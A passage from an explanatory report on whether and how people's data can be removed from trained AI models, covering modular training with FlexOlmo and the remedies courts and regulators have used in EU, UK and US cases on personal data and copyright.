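where $M_i(x)$ is what module $i$ makes of the token and $w_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's module and its entry in the router. No other module ever trained on the data, so nothing else needs to change.

This flexibility reduces performance somewhat. The next table gives average scores on 24 tests for a version with three detachable modules, one each for mathematics, code and educational text. The comparison models were trained on the combined data in the ordinary way.

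| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary training, equal computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary training, all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo beat the model with the same computing budget and scored 3.7 points below the one trained on all the data. It also needed more computation to run. In another experiment, a version with three active modules used 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights.

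Shi and colleagues tested data withdrawal by removing the news module from a larger, seven-module version of the model. The model became worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. This is very close to the outcome contract law would call for when a publisher's licence expires.

This method is less useful to a single person. The same model has a module for Reddit posts, and a Reddit user who changes her mind cannot detach only her own posts. To remove them, the developer would have to retrain the module on 50 billion tokens. Detaching a module also does not remove copies of its data from the public part. While a module is attached, a small amount of its training data can be recovered. Shi and colleagues recovered 0.7% of a sample of 10,000 documents from the mathematics module's data, compared with 0.1% from a model that was not trained on them.

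Modules could also make it much easier to learn how refusals affect a model's values. Researchers could train one module on text from sites that refuse AI crawlers, then ask the model Tice's questions about misaligned behaviour with and without the module. Shi and colleagues measured knowledge, reasoning and writing, but not honesty or other conduct. The comparison would isolate the effect of the text only before post-training. If a developer post-trained the combined model, the module would influence the answers that the other weights learned from, and deleting it later would not undo that.

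### Beyond the developer's reach

All these methods depend on the developer still controlling the model, but anyone can download open weights. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from one popular site 105,029 times in May 2025, and Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate 1 million downloads since its release. Those copies would keep working even if Meta published a corrected version.

Training data can also influence later models, because developers often train new models on text that older ones generated. The Olmo team did this with its questions and answers based on Reddit posts. Removing a post from the older model would not change the newer one. The newer model's developer may have no record of which human writing the generated text was based on, and a search for the original words would find nothing if the older model had rephrased them.

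The last limit, noted in *The Erasure Illusion* (2025), is that the data someone asks a developer to remove is often only part of what the model learned about the subject, because similar information occurs elsewhere in the training data. If three newspapers and a medical blog retold the patient's story, a model that had exactly unlearned the journalist's article could still repeat it. That result would be correct by the strict definition and would resolve the journalist's objection, but the patient would still have to find the other four pages and seek their removal.

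## What courts and regulators have ordered

Suppose the patient in the earlier example proves that a developer unlawfully trained on her medical details. Developers cannot reliably remove one person's data from trained weights, so the authority hearing her case needs another remedy. Courts and regulators have tried fines, payments, injunctions and the destruction of files. A US regulator has also made companies delete small, specialised models.

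### How unlawful training affects later use

The main European guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked for it because national regulators had no common position on trained models. The opinion explains how to assess individual cases but does not decide any.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters whether the finished model is anonymous. A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only with enough evidence that the chance of anyone extracting personal data about people in the training data is insignificant, and so is the chance of the model's answers relating to those people. The assessment must cover any method that the developer or an outsider would be reasonably likely to use.

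A model designed to imitate a particular person's voice can never pass this test. Regulators must decide case by case for most other models. Read literally, the test would exclude almost every general chatbot, because a chatbot that can name the German chancellor is answering a question about someone in its training data. A model that only sorts X-rays is more likely to pass.

The Board then considers three situations, which would affect the patient differently:

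- The developer's model retains her details, and the developer runs a chatbot on it. The regulator decides from the circumstances whether the unlawful training makes the chatbot unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the earlier breach counts in that test.
- A hospital adopts the model. The hospital must make its own check of how the developer trained it, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The greater the risk to people like the patient, the more thorough the check should be.
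- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect later use. A regulator can still act against the training itself.

The last situation gives developers a strong reason to call their models anonymous, and the Board warns that merely asserting this is not enough. Nobody could learn about the patient's illness from such a model, but the developer would still benefit from data it had no right to use.

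A regulator that finds a breach can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the use of the data or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. Any such order must be proportionate. According to the Board, regulators may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider that the developer could retrain the model. For a large language model, the enormous amount of personal data supports ordering erasure, but the enormous cost of retraining counts against it.

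### The dispute over personal data in weights

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection regulator argued that a large language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships that no longer identify anyone. Keeping a model would therefore not count as using personal data. People could demand access to or erasure of personal data in a chatbot's prompts and answers, but not in the model's weights. The regulator said developers must still train models lawfully, but that unlawful training would not make later use of a model unlawful.

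Critics reply that personal data remains personal when somebody encodes it, just as a compressed file still contains text that is unreadable until a program unpacks it. The Board takes this position, and considers that information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Memorisation tests support the critics, at least for details that occur many times in the training data. The 2025 article *Generative AI and data protection* adds that removing some duplicates does not entirely prevent memorisation.

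Hamburg's view is therefore too broad as a general rule. It is more convincing for someone whom the training data mentions once and whose details no realistic method could recover. It also has the practical advantage that a small company that downloads an open model would not be responsible for personal data it can neither find nor remove.

Legislators could end the dispute by changing the definition of personal data, a change the Commission's Digital Omnibus originally included. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises an October paper by Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, on training with personal data and with data that developers wrongly call anonymous. Korff welcomes the withdrawal of the new definition, which he argues would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU, but warns that attempts to revive it continue. A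 narrower definition could take some models outside the GDPR without changing what anyone can extract from them.

Korff also objects to the AI Act's exemption for testing general-purpose models before their release and to its exceptions from the GDPR's rules on sensitive data. His argument about anonymised data extends beyond the dispute over weights to any developer that removes names from a dataset and assumes that the remaining data identifies nobody.

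### Song lyrics in Munich

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered the similar copyright question of whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over nine German song lyrics. GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and repeated large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On 11 November the court largely agreed. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

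The court also held that the text and data mining exception did not cover these copies. It reasoned that the exception allows copying a work to analyse it, but not keeping a memorised song in the model. If higher courts agree, this would help authors who never opted out, because a developer who lawfully trained on their work would still need permission if the model memorised it. Developers cannot fully predict which works a model will memorise, so they would have to test for it after training.

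The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, to give GEMA information about their use, and to pay damages. GEMA may also publish parts of the judgment in the press, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. The court rejected a further claim that falsely attributing altered lyrics to the authors had violated their personality rights. According to the law firm MME (2026), the judges did not consider a chatbot's invented changes a serious enough interference with those rights.

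Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court made developers responsible for preventing further infringement, even though it recognised that they cannot easily remove training data from a model. The court did not order OpenAI to delete a model. The law firm suggests output filters, licences or retraining for future versions. A filter would hide the lyrics from users but leave the copy that the court found in the weights. OpenAI could also comply with part of the order by keeping the weights off German servers, but this would do little for the songwriters.

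OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case is before Munich's Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the lower court expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify the law in the Hungarian case against Google. Szpunar has since advised the Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training in that case, so the Munich judges may have to decide without its guidance.

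GEMA won again in the same court on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno may no longer copy the songs or use them to train its model without permission, and must disclose information about its profits. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages, though the court has not yet set the amount. The ban on training gives the songwriters more control over future models than a filter would, but only for those six songs. This judgment is not final either.

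### Photographs in London

Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion but still argued that the model's maker, Stability AI, had infringed copyright by bringing the finished model into the UK. Getty reasoned that the weights were an infringing copy when they arrived, because producing them in the UK would have been an infringement (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

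To win its copyright claim, Getty had to show that Stability had imported or distributed the model, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. Its weights contained patterns and features learned from the pictures, but "they do not store an infringing copy", according to the ruling as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Getty won only a limited trademark claim, and Stability kept its model.

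Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if it never contained an actual copy. The judge who granted permission wrote that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reports. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. The High Court's ruling stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it.

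The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. In the Munich case, simple prompts produced the lyrics. In London, Getty's argument did not depend on the model being able to reproduce a photograph, and the judge applied a British rule about imported articles. Memorisation varies so much between works that each court's description of the weights may be right for some of them.

The approaches differ more sharply in what they offer people whose work a model learned from but did not memorise. Neither ruling helps the journalist much. A single article about a rare disease is unlikely to remain in the weights word for word, so the Munich reasoning would not apply to it.

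### Anthropic's settlement with authors

The largest payment came from Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Judge William Alsup wrote in his 2025 fair-use ruling that "Anthropic had no entitlement to use pirated copies for a central library" (quoted in JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026).

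Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July, Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works. That is about $3,000 a work before fees and costs, or four times the legal minimum of $750 for ordinary infringement. The copyright owners of each work, such as an author and a publisher, share the money for it. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million, roughly half of what they had asked for.

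The settlement covers only books that have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The journalist's article would not qualify. Owners of works outside the settlement keep their claims. Owners of works it covers give up claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of those works before 25 August 2025, but can still sue over a model's outputs or anything Anthropic does later.

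Under the settlement, silence counts as agreement, so owners who did nothing gave up their past claims. Similarly, a website owner in the EU who sets no opt-out leaves the site open to commercial mining. Only 350 owners validly opted out of the settlement, covering 1,802 works, while others had claimed 440,490 works by mid-April. The owners of about 40,000 works had done neither. The court considered this fair partly because letters and emails had reached potential owners of 99.5% of the works, a kind of notice that web authors rarely receive from developers.

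Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and all copies made from them, except where it has a legal duty to preserve them. It must do so within 30 days after final judgment and confirm the destruction in writing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any version of Claude. This remedy matches the wrong Alsup identified, which was keeping a pirate library. Anthropic has stated that neither collection was in the training data of its commercially released models, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). If that is accurate, deleting the models would not have removed anything learned from those files.

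### Models that companies had to delete

In several settlements, including those with Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has required companies to delete both the data and the models built with it. Its principle is that a company should not profit from a model it built with data it obtained or used improperly.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, it told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, but most users had it on by default and could not turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face data of users who had not given express consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The order did not impose a fine.

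In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that children as young as eight could use. WW had collected children's information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The company paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data it had collected illegally, along with any algorithms derived from it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system often matched innocent customers to people on a watch list, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. A settlement announced in December 2023 required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them, and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC's main complaint was that Rite Aid used the system carelessly,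 so this order is less directly about consent than the other two.

Deletion suited these cases because each company controlled its own systems and used them for a narrow purpose. WW and Rite Aid could keep running their diet programmes and shops without the deleted systems, and Everalbum had already closed its photo app in August 2020. The Everalbum order comes closest to enforcing a refusal of consent, because it required the company to delete both the data and the models built from it. All three cases were settled, so no court tested whether the FTC could impose the same remedy on an unwilling developer.

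### A fine in Italy and a promise in Ireland

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data for ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy for about a month and restored it after giving users more information and a way to object to training on their data.

The authority ended its investigation in late 2024 by fining OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent enough and had not properly checked users' ages. It also ordered a six-month publicity campaign to tell people how ChatGPT uses their data and how to object. It did not order OpenAI to delete a model, although the Board points out that Italian law forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

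OpenAI challenged the decision. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. The case therefore gives little guidance on what unlawful training should cost a developer. Even if the court had upheld the fine, the money would have gone to the state, not to the people whose data was used for training.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in August 2024 to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X had turned this use on by default and had begun training on some users' posts before giving them a setting to refuse. X promised to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and made the promise permanent on 4 September. The Commission then ended the court case and, on the same day, asked the European Data Protection Board for the opinion on trained models.

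X's promise not to use the posts again came much faster than a judgment would have, and it covered users who had never objected. But X did not have to delete Grok, and the promise did not remove anything the model had already learned from the posts. The case ended without a ruling, so it did not establish whether the training was lawful. The Commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts for Grok in April 2025.

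### The AI Office's powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the required copyright policy and public summary of training content. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a company to comply. In serious cases, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

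It is unclear whether the Office has used any of these powers over training data. The AI Accountability Lab counted 20 missing summaries on the day the powers took effect. Not all of these are necessarily breaches, because companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

The Office could help people discover that a developer used their work, but it does not replace a court. The Act does not require it to check each work for copyright compliance. A fine would not compensate the journalist, and a recall would take a model off the European market but would not delete its weights elsewhere.

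### What each remedy gives back

The remedies return very different things to a person who had refused, or who would have refused if anyone had asked.

| Remedy | Example | What the person gets | What the developer can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Italy's fine on OpenAI, since annulled | Nothing directly | The data and the model |
| Payment | Anthropic's settlement | About $3,000 a work before costs, shared among its owners | The model |
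| Deleting the dataset | Anthropic's pirated files | An end to further use of those copies | Anything a model learned from them |
| Deleting the model | Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid | Removal of the data's influence from that model | The right to build a new one lawfully |
| Filtering outputs | One way to respond to the Munich ruling | Less exposure or unwanted copying | The weights |
| Promise about training | X's promise over Grok | Protection from further use of the data covered | Models it has already trained |

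The best remedy depends on why the person refused. The journalist wanted a fee, so a payment would give him or her nearly what a licence would have. Payment does less for a novelist who would not have sold at any price, because it turns the refusal into a sale. The patient mainly wants to keep her illness private, so a reliable filter would help her more than a share of a fine. For cases like hers, the Board suggests that developers let people report when a model repeats their data, and that developers respond by trying unlearning techniques.

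Someone who objected to contributing to a model at all, perhaps because of how its developer might use it, gets what they wanted only if the developer deletes the model or never trains on their data. Paying them or keeping their data out of the model's outputs leaves their contribution in place, along with any effect it had on the model's values. For example, a filter that blocks a novelist's sentences would not change what the model learned from her characters about loyalty or deceit.

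None of these authorities ordered a developer to delete a large general-purpose model. European regulators have the power in principle, but an order must be proportionate, which is a serious obstacle. Deleting a chatbot because of one patient's data would take it away from millions of users, and would not recover copies of open weights that people had already downloaded. The case for deletion is stronger if a developer knowingly trained on a large amount of unlawful data, since a fine might then cost less than getting permission would have.

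As a compromise, a regulator or court could order the developer to leave the data out of its next model and retire the old one by a fixed date. This would cost much less than immediate deletion because developers already replace their models often. The person whose data was used would have to wait, and the developer would need to keep good enough records to find the data and its copies before training again.
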